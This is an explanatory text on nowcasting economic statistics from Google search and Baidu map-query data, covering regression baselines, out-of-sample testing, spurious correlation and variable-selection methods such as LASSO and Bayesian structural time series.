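Larson and Sinclair estimate each week's claims a week before their release, on the Thursday when the previous week's claims come out. Waiting for the complete week of searches would give a lead of only a few days. Google's data arrive with a delay of about 36 hours, so on Thursday morning they have searches for Sunday and Monday of the current week. They enter these two days as one term and the whole previous week as another, each with its own coefficient. Because searches vary by day of the week, they divide the two-day figure by its value on a Sunday and Monday in February and the weekly figure by its value for that whole February week. A single term for the latest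 seven days gave worse estimates, perhaps because it mixed days from the current week with days from the previous one.

### Car sales

Choi and Varian added two of Google's categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance", to the car model. R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the regression explains, rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so the typical in-sample error fell by about a fifth. More searches for trucks and SUVs went with higher sales, but more searches for insurance went with lower sales once the other terms were in the model. Choi and Varian do not explain the negative relationship. One possibility is that many insurance searches come from owners looking for a cheaper policy on their current car, which people do more when money is short.

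To find out whether the improvement would survive outside the sample, they imitated the position of a forecaster month by month:

1. Fit both regressions to the data from January 2004 to May 2005.
2. Estimate June 2005 from the sales of May 2005 and June 2004. The second regression also uses the searches of June 2005.
3. Compare both estimates with the official figure and record the misses.
4. Add June 2005 to the data, refit both regressions, estimate July, and continue to the summer of 2011.

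The out-of-sample MAE was 6.34% without searches and 5.66% with them, a reduction of about 11%. During the recession, from December 2007 to June 2009, adding searches reduced it from 8.86% to 6.96%, or by 21%. These errors are much larger than the 1% for "same as last month" in 2026 because Choi and Varian used sales without seasonal adjustment, which swing widely from month to month.

The recession covers 19 of the roughly 74 test months but accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total reduction in error. In the other months the MAE fell only from about 5.5% to 5.2%.

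A *rolling window* has a fixed length, so the oldest month drops out whenever a new one enters, but Choi and Varian use the term for a window that grows. The code in *Predicting using the author data*, an online rerun of the car example that reproduces the published errors, starts every regression in January 2004. A growing window gives steadier coefficients because it contains more data, but a fixed one adapts faster if people change how they search. The analyst can try both.

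Two weaknesses of the test make the gain less certain. The data file has no sales before 2004, so the twelve-month lag uses up that whole year and the first regressions rest on only the five months from January to May 2005. The query model has five coefficients, enough to fit any five months perfectly, so its first few estimates are close to arbitrary. The Census Bureau's series goes back to 1992, so anyone repeating the exercise can fill in the missing lags, but should still begin the test a year or two later. The other weakness is that Choi and Varian chose the two categories after "a little experimentation" with the full sample, so the test used some information from the future. Later replications were less favourable. In *Predicting using the author data*, freshly downloaded search data increased the overall error but still reduced the error in the recession. Coupé (2018), in *Replicating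 "Predicting the Present with Google Trends"*, found a much smaller gain in fit once the data ran to 2017.

### Benefit claims

The second example in the 2012 paper uses weekly initial claims from January 2004 to July 2011, seasonally adjusted and in logs. The baseline has one lag:

y(t) = 0.255 + 0.980 × y(t−1) + e(t)

If the coefficient were exactly 1, the series would be a *random walk*, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. The best estimate from past values alone would then be the last value, plus a constant if the series drifts steadily. The coefficient for claims is 0.98, so they are very nearly a random walk.

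Choi and Varian then added the categories "Jobs" and "Welfare & Unemployment". Both coefficients were small and only marginally significant. A ten-point rise in welfare searches raised the estimate for the week by about 0.4%. The out-of-sample MAE rose from 3.37% to 3.68%. The published article reports this as a 5.95% loss, but the increase between the two figures is 9.2%.

In the recession, by contrast, adding the searches reduced the MAE from 3.98% to 3.44%, or by 14%. Since the whole period includes the recession, the searches must have raised the error in the remaining weeks by more than the overall figures suggest. Choi and Varian also looked at four episodes in which claims changed direction.

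| Episode | MAE without queries | MAE with queries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2009 | 3.06% | 2.40% | 22% |
| December 2009–February 2010 | 3.56% | 3.13% | 12% |
| July 2010 (one date) | 5.13% | 5.10% | 1% |
| January–May 2011 | 2.52% | 2.45% | 3% |

Adding queries reduced the error in all four episodes, but only the first two reductions are large, and each of those is based on a few weeks of data. Choi and Varian chose the episodes after seeing the full series. A forecaster in March 2009 did not know that claims were about to peak, so could not have known to switch to the query model then.

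A test's result can depend on the period it covers. Three years before the journal article, *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits* (Varian and Choi, 2009) reported that searches cut the error for claims by 15.74%. According to the slides, the test covered the 24 weeks from 18 January to 27 June 2009. Those weeks fall almost entirely within the recession and include the spring in which the queries helped most.

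The regression coefficients may explain why the query model did worse immediately after the recession. With searches included, the coefficient on last week's claims fell from 0.98 to 0.92. With a coefficient of 0.92, each estimate moves about 8% of the way from last week's value to a level that depends on the searches. This helps if searches indicate the right level. But people who lost their jobs months ago also search for vacancies and benefit offices, while initial claims count only those who have just applied. Choi and Varian note that claims tend to peak a few months before the unemployment rate does. In those months searches probably stayed high while claims fell, so the query terms would have made the estimates too high.

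### When a query can beat the last value

When a statistic is close to a random walk, last week's value already shows its general level, so a query series improves the estimate only if it moves with the new step, e(t).

A rule of thumb shows how much a query has to add. Let r be the correlation between the query term and the baseline's misses, after allowing for the lags. With the ideal coefficient, the query would remove a share r² of the squared error. The analyst has to estimate the coefficient from n past periods, however, and the uncertainty in it adds back a share of about 1/n. The query therefore pays only if

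r² > 1/n

With 60 months of data, r must exceed 0.13 for the query to reduce the RMSE at all, and must reach about 0.44 to reduce it by 10%. The rule assumes that the coefficient stays the same, so in practice r needs to be higher.

In calm periods the misses are small and have many causes that don't affect searches, such as a snowstorm or a few large fleet orders. Most of the movement in the search index in those months comes from curiosity and sampling noise, so r is close to zero. When a recession starts, the misses become large and share a cause with the searches, since people who stop buying cars also stop looking at them. The lags then mislead the model. If sales have been growing by 1% a month and begin to fall by 4%, an estimate that adds the usual growth to the last value misses by about five points, and it keeps missing in the same direction until enough bad months have entered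 the data.

Other early signals can also improve on a model that uses only lags. In *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025) forecast US GDP growth with a single lag and a probability of recession estimated from financial data, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. In tests from 1981 to 2016 using the data available at each date, this model beat the lag-only model over the whole period, with the largest gains in recessions. The pattern in Choi and Varian's results is therefore not specific to Google searches, and queries need to be compared with these other signals as well as with the lags.

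Spring 2020 allows such a comparison. Initial claims jumped from about 250,000 to 2.9 million in one week and to 6 million in the next. Larson and Sinclair estimated them week by week with several models, all of which missed the first jump by 80–90%. The following week, the national model based on searches for "unemployment" missed by 37% and the lag models by more than 50%. A model based on the dates when states declared an emergency missed by only 27%, and a week later by 4%, because the states that had declared early showed what would happen in the others. From late April the lag models were the most accurate, with errors of 1–6%.

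### Why a high R-squared says little

The lag-only model of claims had an R-squared of 0.961, far above the car model's 0.72, although it does little more than repeat last week's number. R-squared compares a model's errors with the total variation in the series. Claims move far from their average, so their total variation is large, and last week's value accounts for nearly all of it.

In an invented example, claims start at 300,000 and rise each week by either 10,000 or 20,000, with equal probability. Over eight weeks they reach 310, 330, 340, 360, 370, 390, 400 and 420 thousand. The estimate "last week plus 15,000" is wrong by 5,000 every time. Its R-squared is 0.98 for the level of claims but zero for the weekly change, the only part that needed estimating, because it predicts the same change every week.

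For the same reason, small differences between high values of R-squared are hard to interpret. When Choi and Varian added searches to the claims model, R-squared rose from 0.961 to 0.962. The typical in-sample error fell by less than 2%, and the out-of-sample error rose. An analyst given a query model with an R-squared of 0.96 should ask for the R-squared of a model with only the lag, or for how well the query model fits changes in the series.

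### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, including a downturn that begins in September. The statistic is a country's monthly furniture sales, seasonally adjusted. To keep the arithmetic short enough for a spreadsheet, the coefficient on last month's sales is fixed at 1, close to the value for claims. Each model then has to estimate only the percentage change from last month, which for small changes is nearly the same as the change in logs:

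- lag model: change in sales = a
- query model: change in sales = a + c × change in search index

The analyst refits both models every month to the previous six months. In the lag model, a is the average change in sales over those months. In the query model, c and a are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to the six pairs of changes, which a spreadsheet's SLOPE and INTERCEPT functions calculate.

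For July she uses January to June. Sales grew by 1% a month on average, and the slope is 0.25. The search index rose by 2 points in July, so the lag model gives 1% and the query model 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5%. If sales were $200 million in June, the estimates for July are $202 million and $203 million. The official figure is $200 million, so the query model has the larger error.

By September the window covers March to August, with average growth of 0.67% and a slope that has fallen to 0.15. August's sales were $202 million, and the index has just dropped 12 points. The lag model predicts growth of 0.67%, or sales of $203.4 million. The query model predicts 0.67 − 0.15 × 12 = −1.13%, or $199.7 million. Sales actually fell 4%, to $193.9 million.

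| Month | Change in search index (points) | Change in sales (%) | Lag estimate (%) | Query estimate (%) | Lag miss | Query miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 2 | | | | |
| February | −2 | 1 | | | | |
| March | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| April | 4 | 2 | | | | |
| May | −4 | 0 | | | | |
| June | 0 | 1 | | | | |
| July | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| August | −2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
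| September | −12 | −4 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| October | −8 | −3 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| November | 2 | 1 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| December | 4 | 1 | −0.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Over the six test months, the MAE is 2.1 percentage points for the lag model and 1.2 for the query model. In July and August, the lag model's MAE is 0.7 and the query model's is 1.1, so an analyst who tested only those months would have dropped the search data. The lag model also does badly in November and December, after sales have recovered, because its six-month average still includes the months when sales were down.

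The query model got the direction right in September but estimated less than a third of the fall because its slope was too small. The slope was 0.15 in the calm months and rose to 0.34 as soon as September entered the window. In calm months, most changes in the index are noise unrelated to sales, which flattens the fitted line. A model fitted only to quiet years is therefore likely to underestimate the fall in the first month of a downturn, even when searches fully reflect it.

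## Estimating same-day activity from map queries

By midnight, a map service has counted how many people looked up each cinema, car dealer or shopping mall that day. These counts suit the daily version of the regression, which uses the values from one day and seven days earlier. *Measuring economic activity in China with mobile big data* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the Baidu preprint, fits this regression to two shopping malls and to China's cinemas. It makes simpler comparisons for Apple's stores and for whole industries.

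### From a query to a count

Baidu's catalogue holds about 50 million places. Baidu sorts them into 30 categories and about 240 subcategories, according to Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Measuring Economic Activity in China with Mobile Big Data*. A search for one Wal-Mart branch can therefore count towards the branch, the chain or all supermarkets. The researchers prepared the counts in three steps:

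1. Drop repeats of a query by the same user within an hour.
2. Add up the remaining queries for a place, a chain or a category.
3. Divide a category's total by all map queries, so that growth in the number of Baidu users does not look like economic growth.

People often make several map queries for one visit. Wu, Wu and Zhang (2015), in *Predict User In-World Activity via Integration of Map Query and Mobility Trace*, studied 118 million map queries by four million Baidu users and found that users rephrase a search to get a better result, look up several places before choosing one, and search again just before they arrive. Removing repeated queries doesn't correct for the second habit, since someone who compares five restaurants and eats at one still adds five to the restaurant count. This overcount does no harm as long as people keep comparing about the same number of places per visit.

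Wu and colleagues also checked whether each user's phone came within 200 metres of the place searched for in the next 15 days, with a wider radius for distant destinations. It did so after 42.6% of queries. Of those visits, a quarter took place within half an hour of the query, over half within two hours, 81% within a day and 95% within a week. This timing supports a model that relates today's visits to today's queries, although about a fifth of the visits come later. Hotel queries led to a visit most often, at 52%, so a total that adds hotel queries to restaurant queries combines queries that lead to visits at different rates. All four million users had searched in Beijing on New Year's Day 2015, and people elsewhere may behave differently.

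An estimate made at noon needs its own regression, fitted only to morning queries, just as a monthly estimate made in the second week needs one fitted only to first-week queries. Peak query hours differ by type of place. Wu and colleagues found that hospital queries peak at eight in the morning and restaurant queries around mealtimes. At the Forbidden City, Zhou and colleagues found two peaks in queries each day before the crowd reached its maximum, so the first peak there doesn't mean that searching is over.

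### Two shopping malls

For each mall, Dong and colleagues fitted a model with lags only and then added the day's map queries, q(t):

y(t) = a + b1 × y(t−1) + b7 × y(t−7) + c × q(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the number of visitors on day t. The data cover 74 days.

| | Mall I, lags only | Mall I, with queries | Mall II, lags only | Mall II, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors yesterday | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
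| Visitors seven days ago | 0.811 | 0.078 | 0.866 | 0.030 |
| Queries today | | 2.60 | | 5.10 |
| R-squared | 0.727 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.931 |

The typical in-sample error fell by about 45% at both malls. With queries in the model, the figure from a week ago adds almost nothing. It had accounted for busy Saturdays, but queries also reflect that pattern because people search more at weekends. Queries alone gave R-squared values of 0.880 and 0.910, higher than the two lags together.

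Each additional query was associated with 2.6 more visitors at the first mall and 5.1 more at the second. The ratio probably depends on how many customers already know the way, so an analyst can't apply one mall's ratio to another. She needs some visitor counts for each place before she can estimate its visitors from queries.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Dong and colleagues report only in-sample fit for the malls. More seriously, the visitor numbers are estimates from Baidu's location data, so the query counts and the visitor counts both come from the same company's users. If a new version of the app or a rainy Saturday makes more people open Baidu Maps, both counts can rise even if no more people visit the mall.

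Revenue data provide some independent support for the location data. Dong and colleagues compared monthly revenue for three commercial areas, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, with the number of phones that stayed there for more than ten minutes. The correlation was 0.94 in each city, partly because visits and revenue both follow the holiday calendar. The comparison also uses monthly revenue, whereas the mall regressions depend on accurate daily visitor counts, which door counters could have checked directly.

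### Cinema takings

Cinemas offer a better test because the box office figures come from outside Baidu. Dong and colleagues used map queries for cinemas to estimate China's daily box office in 2015, which averaged 118 million yuan and is officially reported about a day late. This time they also included queries from the previous day and from seven days earlier.

| | Lags only | With queries |
|---|---|---|
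| Takings yesterday | 0.557 | 0.805 |
| Takings seven days ago | 0.264 | 0.083 |
| Queries today | | 0.471 |
| Queries yesterday | | −0.348 |
| Queries seven days ago | | −0.045 |
| R-squared | 0.489 | 0.934 |

The negative coefficient on yesterday's queries seems to say that more searching yesterday means smaller takings today. A few people who went to the cinema yesterday will indeed stay at home today, but the size of the coefficient points to a simpler explanation. Suppose that takings depend on the same day's queries, with a coefficient of 0.471, and that any gap between takings and queries fades by about a fifth each day. Then the best estimate is

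today's estimate = 0.471 × today's queries + 0.805 × (yesterday's takings − 0.471 × yesterday's queries)

Multiplying out the bracket gives yesterday's queries a coefficient of −0.805 × 0.471 = −0.379, close to the −0.348 in the table. The same calculation for the weekly lag gives −0.083 × 0.471 = −0.039, compared with −0.045 in the table.

Suppose, as an invented example of the correction, that yesterday's queries were 20 above average. That implied cinema takings 9.4 above average, but actual takings were 15 above. Today's queries are 40 above average, which implies takings 18.8 above. The model adds roughly four-fifths of yesterday's surplus of 5.6, for an estimate of about 23 above average. The surplus may come from anything that changes takings per query for several days, such as higher ticket prices or a film so popular that people go to their usual cinema without looking it up.

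In Dong and colleagues' out-of-sample test, which began on 1 July 2015, the model with queries had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 13.2 million yuan, or 11% of an average day's takings. This was 67% lower than the lag-only model's MAE, which must therefore have been about 40 million yuan. In Choi and Varian's test on car sales, searches reduced the error by 11%.

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Its only inputs are takings from the previous day and from the same day a week earlier, so it has no information about which films are showing and misses badly when a blockbuster opens. Queries for cinemas jump that day, but release dates and public holidays are known in advance. Dong and colleagues left out budgets and the number of screens because they had no data on them. A baseline with opening dates, screens and holidays would probably have missed by much less than 40 million yuan,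 and the published results don't show how much queries would have improved it.

The practical gain is also small for cinemas, since the day's queries are complete only at midnight and the official figure arrives the next day. The method would be more useful for an industry whose daily sales nobody publishes, but the analyst would then have no daily target to fit the model to.

### Using the error to detect fraud

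If map queries follow real audiences, a cinema that invents ticket sales should report more revenue than its queries imply. Dong and colleagues tested this on *Monster Hunt* (called *Monster Hunter* in the paper), a 2015 Chinese hit that grossed about 2.4 billion yuan. Press reports said that cinemas belonging to the film's producer had scheduled nearly empty midnight screenings. The researchers compared about 30 of these cinemas with 30 control cinemas, estimating each group's revenue from map queries between July and September and plotting the errors.

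The error stayed small and stable for the control group, but for the producer's cinemas it rose sharply from 25 August to 16 September and then fell back. A general change, such as a new version of the app, would have raised the error in both groups.

Anyone who repeats the test should leave the previous day's takings out of the model, because including them would hide most of a sustained fraud. Suppose a cinema group adds 10 million yuan of false sales every day, and the analyst uses the coefficients from the national model. On the first day, the gap between reported and estimated sales is the full 10 million. On the second day, the lag adds 8 million of the false sales to the estimate, and the gap shrinks to 2 million. After a week, the second lag also takes effect, and only about 1 million remains.

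A large error is a reason to examine a cinema's accounts, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because an employer who buys out a screening for its staff also produces ticket sales without searches. The researchers knew beforehand which cinemas were under suspicion. To learn how often the method flags honest cinemas, they would have had to run it on many groups picked at random.

### Apple's stores

The Apple test is more demanding because its aim is to estimate a company's revenue from map queries. Dong and colleagues counted queries for 12 Apple Stores in mainland China, all opened before 2015, and compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2015, queries rose 15.4% and Apple's reported revenue in China rose 14%. In the first quarter of 2016, queries fell 24.5% and revenue fell 26%.

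Two quarters cannot establish a relation, however close the numbers are. The forecast for the following quarter is the useful evidence, and the record there is mixed. Apple (2016) reported that revenue in Greater China fell 33% from a year earlier, from $13,230 million to $8,848 million.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated change | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's public forecast, 22 July 2016 | about −20% | 13 |
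| Preprint | −23% to −34% | within the range |
| Journal article, 2017 | −34% | 1 |
| Rule: same change as the previous quarter | −26% | 7 |

The first figure comes from China Daily (2016), which published a Bloomberg story on Baidu's forecast four days before Apple announced its results. The preprint's range is in the version that Dong and colleagues posted on 2 August, a week after the announcement. The journal article gives the 34%, which it dates to a month before the results, but omits the range and the 20%. A reader who sees only the article will conclude that the method was almost exactly right. The only forecast the press reported before the announcement was less accurate than a rule that uses no map data.

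Revenue was also a poor target for a count of store visits because Apple books revenue when it sells to a carrier or reseller, and in that quarter it let its partners run down their stocks. On the earnings call, transcribed in *This is Tim* (Ritchie and Sargent, 2016), chief executive Tim Cook said that Apple had reduced these stocks by about $3.6 billion worldwide, with by far the largest portion in Greater China. If the region accounted for half, adding back $1.8 billion would reduce its 33% fall in revenue to about 20%. This rough estimate suggests that Baidu's public forecast may have been a better estimate of what customers bought than of what Apple reported.

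Another mismatch is that Greater China includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, while all 12 stores were on the mainland. According to *In China, Apple’s Local Competition Takes a Bite Out of its Revenue* (2016), Cook said mainland sales fell only 2% after removing currency effects. If he was right, the −34% forecast from mainland stores matched the regional total largely by luck.

The choice of stores can also bias the count. A fixed list of older stores stops new openings from inflating the total, but Apple was expanding and opened its 41st store in Greater China that quarter. When a customer switches to a new branch closer to home, the count for the old one falls even though Apple hasn't lost the customer.

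### Whole industries

Adding up queries by category gives an index for an industry. Dong and colleagues built several, each with its 2014 average set to 100, and compared two of them with outside figures.

| Industry | Places covered | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | about 190,000 | Sales figures from the industry association | 0.913 |
| Restaurants | almost 3 million | Card payments at 100 leading restaurants | 0.764 |

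The series run from January 2014 to June 2016, so each correlation uses at most 30 months of data. Car sales and car queries both rose over the period, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Dong and colleagues fitted no baseline model here, so their results don't show whether the car index would have predicted sales better than the previous month's sales did.

The restaurant index followed card payments for most of the period, then diverged, falling to 85 in June 2016. Ordinary restaurants may have been struggling while the 100 leading ones held up, or diners may have begun to order through delivery apps, which need no map search. The index also falls if people use Baidu Maps more for other purposes, such as checking the traffic on the way to work, because those searches increase the denominator. Comparing the index with official restaurant sales by region might have separated these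 explanations.

The researchers also tried to predict the stock market from queries for banks and brokers. Their rule bought the Shanghai index for a week if queries exceeded the average of the previous three weeks, and otherwise bet on a fall. Between January 2014 and April 2016 it returned 49.3% a year, against 17.5% for buying and holding, before trading costs. The period contains one boom and one crash, so the result may depend on a few weeks with large price moves, and the paper reports no test on a later period.

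### Correcting for a changing user base

The denominator is a crude remedy for growth in the number of users. For its location data, the Baidu team used a better one, a panel of continuous users. They kept only people whose phones had recorded at least one position in every month of a 13-month window, then moved the window forward a month at a time. Thirteen months is the shortest window that contains the same month twice. The index then grows by the change within the panel:

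index(t) = index(t−12) × panel's visits in month t ÷ same panel's visits in month t−12

Suppose that last June 10,000 users made 1,000 visits to a mall. This June 12,000 users made 1,150 visits, an apparent rise of 15%. But 9,000 of the users were in the data both years, and visits by this panel fell 3%, from 900 to 870. The apparent rise came from new users.

Dong and colleagues applied the panel to shopping districts and to workers in 2,000 industrial parks. On this measure, employment in manufacturing parks was more than 5% lower than a year earlier for most of the period, while high-tech parks grew by more than 3.5%. The panel has its own bias because it leaves out anyone who has just bought a first smartphone, many of whom are young and starting work. Baidu's users were already unrepresentative, with more than 90% of those in the researchers' sample aged 15 to 45, compared with less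 than half of China's population.

They did not build a panel for map queries, which would be harder because queries are much rarer than positions. Wu and colleagues' users made 29 map queries each in three months, while their phones recorded about 1,590 positions. Requiring a restaurant query every month would keep only people who eat out often, and the index would miss those who stopped eating out. The analyst should use positions, or any use of the app, to decide who belongs to the panel, and count that group's queries, including the zeros.

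People may also search less as they gain experience with the app. Someone who has used a map for a year may know the way to most of the places they like, so a panel's queries could decline while its visits stay the same. One solution is to compare queries per person between groups with equal experience, such as this June's users who have been active for 13 months and last June's users who had been active for 13 months at that time. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the effect of experience cancels out.

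All of this requires records of individual users, which only Baidu has. All six researchers behind the Baidu study worked there at the time, three as employees and three as interns. Baidu offered the finished indices on a website and through Bloomberg's terminals, so outsiders could compare an index with official figures but could not rebuild it with another panel or denominator. Nowcasters also have to trust that Baidu cleaned the data properly.

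### Apple's counts of direction requests

From April 2020 to April 2022, Apple published a publicly downloadable daily index of requests for directions in Apple Maps. It covered countries, regions and cities, with separate series for driving, walking and public transport. Each series starts at 100 on 13 January 2020.

The baseline date was a Monday, which makes the index easy to misread. If people in a city usually ask for directions 30% more often on Saturdays than on Mondays, a normal Saturday scores 130. A Saturday at 117 is then 10% below normal, although the index seems to show a rise of 17%. Dividing by the usual value for the weekday, or including a seven-day lag, solves this problem. Seasonal effects are harder to estimate because the file begins about two months before the first lockdowns in Europe and America, so it contains no ordinary summer or Christmas.

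Apple's figures are also less specific than Baidu's. They show the mode of transport people planned to use but not their destination, so a drive to a restaurant and a drive to a hospital count the same. An analyst could add them to a daily model of total card spending, but could not use them to build an index for car dealers. Commuters who know the route rarely ask for directions, so the series mostly reflects less familiar trips. Apple did not tie requests to a lasting record of each user, so analysts cannot use the data to follow the same people over time.

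Google's Community Mobility Reports, from the same period, are based on the location history of users who had switched that setting on. They show how visits to groups of places, such as shops or workplaces, differed from the same weekday in early 2020. The two sources can give different results without either being wrong. In a lockdown, direction requests may fall much further than visits to food shops, because people still walk to the corner shop and don't need directions to get there.

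## Choosing which queries to include

An analyst who estimates visits to a mall from map queries can count the queries for that mall, but a user of Google Trends has to choose among millions of queries and several hundred categories, with monthly data that start only in 2004. Scott and Varian (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, had several hundred candidate categories and about 100 months of data, which they call a "fat regression" because it has more possible predictors than observations.

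With 100 months of data and 100 query series, ordinary regression can fit every past month exactly, even if the series are unrelated to economic activity. Its estimate for the next month would then be worthless. To avoid this, the analyst has to discard most of the series or limit how much each one can contribute.

### Matches by chance

The usual 5% test accepts a series if unrelated data would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time, so on average one in 20 irrelevant series will pass.

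| Irrelevant series tested | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% |

With 100 months of data, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to pass a significance test at the 5% level. The best of 1,000 irrelevant series will typically reach about 0.34. Including that series would add noise to every future estimate, even though the r² rule of thumb implies that it removes 12% of the squared error.

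The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 series the threshold becomes 0.005%, and a series needs a correlation of about 0.4 to pass. This excludes nearly all chance matches, but it also rejects a real and useful predictor with a correlation of 0.3.

### Shared trends and seasons

The arithmetic above assumes that each month is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of sales or searches. Two series that both climb from 2004 to 2012 will be highly correlated whatever they measure, because both are below their averages in the early years and above them in the later ones. Seasons have a similar effect, because two series that happen to peak in November will do so together every year.

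Scott and Varian came across this when they looked for queries related to the FBI's monthly count of background checks on gun buyers. They used Google Correlate, a since-discontinued tool that returned the queries most correlated with a series the user supplied. The top ten included "bread" and "baking" among the names of guns and ammunition, because hunting season in many states starts around Thanksgiving. After they added a trend and a seasonal pattern to the model, the best predictor by far was "gun stores", which had ranked only 36th on the list. Adding that query more than halved the in-sample MAE.

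Even series without a steady trend can match by accident. Richman and Roberts (2023), in *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*, uploaded about 500 artificial random walks to Google Correlate, each with 630 weekly values. The walks were randomly generated, so no query could have had any real connection with them. Google Correlate still found a query with a correlation above 0.6 for 99% of them. The best match averaged 0.87, and in one case in 20 it was 0.97 or higher. A random walk makes only a few large swings in 12 years, and among millions of queries some will have swung at the same times.

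Initial claims behave much like a random walk, so even a query whose correlation with their level is 0.95 may be useless. Comparing queries with the baseline model's errors is safer, but if there are many candidates, some will still match by chance. Richman and Roberts suggest simulating many random series that behave like the target and finding the query that best matches each one. A query is then kept only if it matches the real target more closely than most of those best matches.

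### Choosing by judgement

The oldest method is to pick queries that people would plausibly type before or during the activity. It works well when the activity has its own vocabulary, as claiming benefits does. It also keeps the number of tests small, as long as the analyst counts the series she tried and rejected. Richman and Roberts recommend settling on a short list before looking at the data and disclosing every discarded term.

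Choosing queries by judgement has two weaknesses. Some statistics, such as consumer confidence, have no obvious related searches. A list of specific phrases can also go out of date as people stop using them. Varian prefers categories for housing because a real estate category will probably still exist.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage lets the analyst keep a long list but makes large coefficients costly. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression and LASSO each add a penalty to that sum:

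- ridge: sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients
- LASSO: sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute values

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, both methods reduce to ordinary regression. The table shows the effect of the penalty at λ = 1 on three invented queries, which are uncorrelated and scaled so that each query's squared values sum to 1.

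| | Ordinary regression | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Query B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Query C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

In this simple case, ridge divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, so even weak queries stay in the model. LASSO moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero, so query C drops out. Ridge is suitable when many queries each contribute a little to the prediction, and LASSO when the target depends on only a few.

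LASSO is less dependable when queries resemble each other. Given "unemployment office" and "filing for unemployment", it may keep one and drop the other, and sampling noise in a fresh download can reverse the choice. The elastic net combines the two penalties and tends to keep similar queries together. Heikkinen and Heimonen (2025), in *Online Search Behavior and Consumer Intent*, write its penalty as

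λ × sum of (α × squared coefficient + (1 − α) × absolute coefficient)

so that α = 1 gives ridge and α = 0 gives LASSO.

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data, measuring its errors on the rest, and keeping the λ with the smallest error. Because the split is random, Heikkinen and Heimonen ran each method five times and averaged the results. With monthly data, testing only on later months is safer, because a random split lets the model train on data from after the months it predicts. It also helps to put all the queries on the same scale, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients, and to leave the lags out of the penalty, which would otherwise shrink the most useful predictors along with the rest.

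### Combining queries into a few series

Another option is to combine the queries instead of choosing among them. *Principal components* finds the weighted average that captures the most of the queries' joint movement. It doesn't use the target, so if every query in a group has a strong summer peak, the first component will mostly reflect that peak. *Partial least squares* also builds a weighted average, but gives more weight to queries that move with the target, so a query that swings widely for unrelated reasons counts for less.

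Heikkinen and Heimonen compared partial least squares with principal components on 181 Google categories, sorted into 16 groups such as travel, jobs and law. They reduced each group to one series and used it to nowcast American consumer confidence and private consumption, re-estimating the weights each month on past data. Partial least squares had the lower RMSE for confidence in all 16 groups, but principal components did better for consumption in 11 of them.

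A method that uses the target can find a real relation faster, but it can also fit chance correlations, and the first estimates in this test used about a year of monthly data. Principal components is the safer choice when all the queries in a group measure roughly the same thing, because averaging them cancels part of the noise in each. Both methods make it hard to tell which query moved the estimate.

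### Screening before shrinkage

When there are hundreds of thousands of candidate terms, analysts often discard most of them with a quick test before fitting a model. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (Mulc and Steele, 2024) describes an influenza model that kept only terms whose correlation with the flu rate exceeded 0.5, then applied the elastic net to those terms. Ferrara and Simoni similarly screen Google categories before using ridge regression to nowcast GDP. Screening saves computation and leaves fewer irrelevant series in the shrinkage step.

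Screening also makes it easy to spoil an out-of-sample test without noticing. Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 irrelevant series on data from 2004 to 2012, keeps the 50 that pass, and then tests her model on 2010 to 2012. She used those three years to choose the 50, so the model will probably look good in them. To avoid this, she has to repeat the screening at every step of the test, using only the months before the one she is estimating.

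### Scott and Varian's model

Scott and Varian combined selection with a model of the trend and season. They call the result *Bayesian structural time series*, and Scott wrote the R package bsts to fit it. The model splits the statistic into four parts:

y(t) = level(t) + season(t) + query effect(t) + error(t)

Each period, the level changes by the slope plus a random step, and the slope itself changes gradually. The seasonal effects can also change from year to year. The Kalman filter updates the level, slope and seasonal effects as each official figure arrives. If the model predicted 400,000 claims and the figure is 420,000, the filter raises the level by part of the gap, perhaps to 410,000. The more erratic the weekly figures, the smaller that part.

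The query effect is an ordinary regression, the sum of each query's value times its coefficient. Its unusual feature is the *prior*, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. This *spike and slab* prior gives every coefficient a high probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the remaining probability over a range of other values (the slab). If the analyst expects three out of 100 queries to matter, each query starts with a 3% chance of being in the model. She can raise the chance for queries she has reason to trust.

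The software then draws thousands of plausible versions of the model. Each draw has four steps:

1. Subtract the current query effect from the statistic, and draw a trend and seasonal pattern that fit the remainder.
2. Subtract that trend and seasonal pattern from the statistic, which leaves the part that queries might explain.
3. Take the queries one at a time and decide at random whether each is in or out. The odds depend on the prior and on how much the query improves the fit, given the others currently in.
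4. Draw coefficients for the queries that are in.

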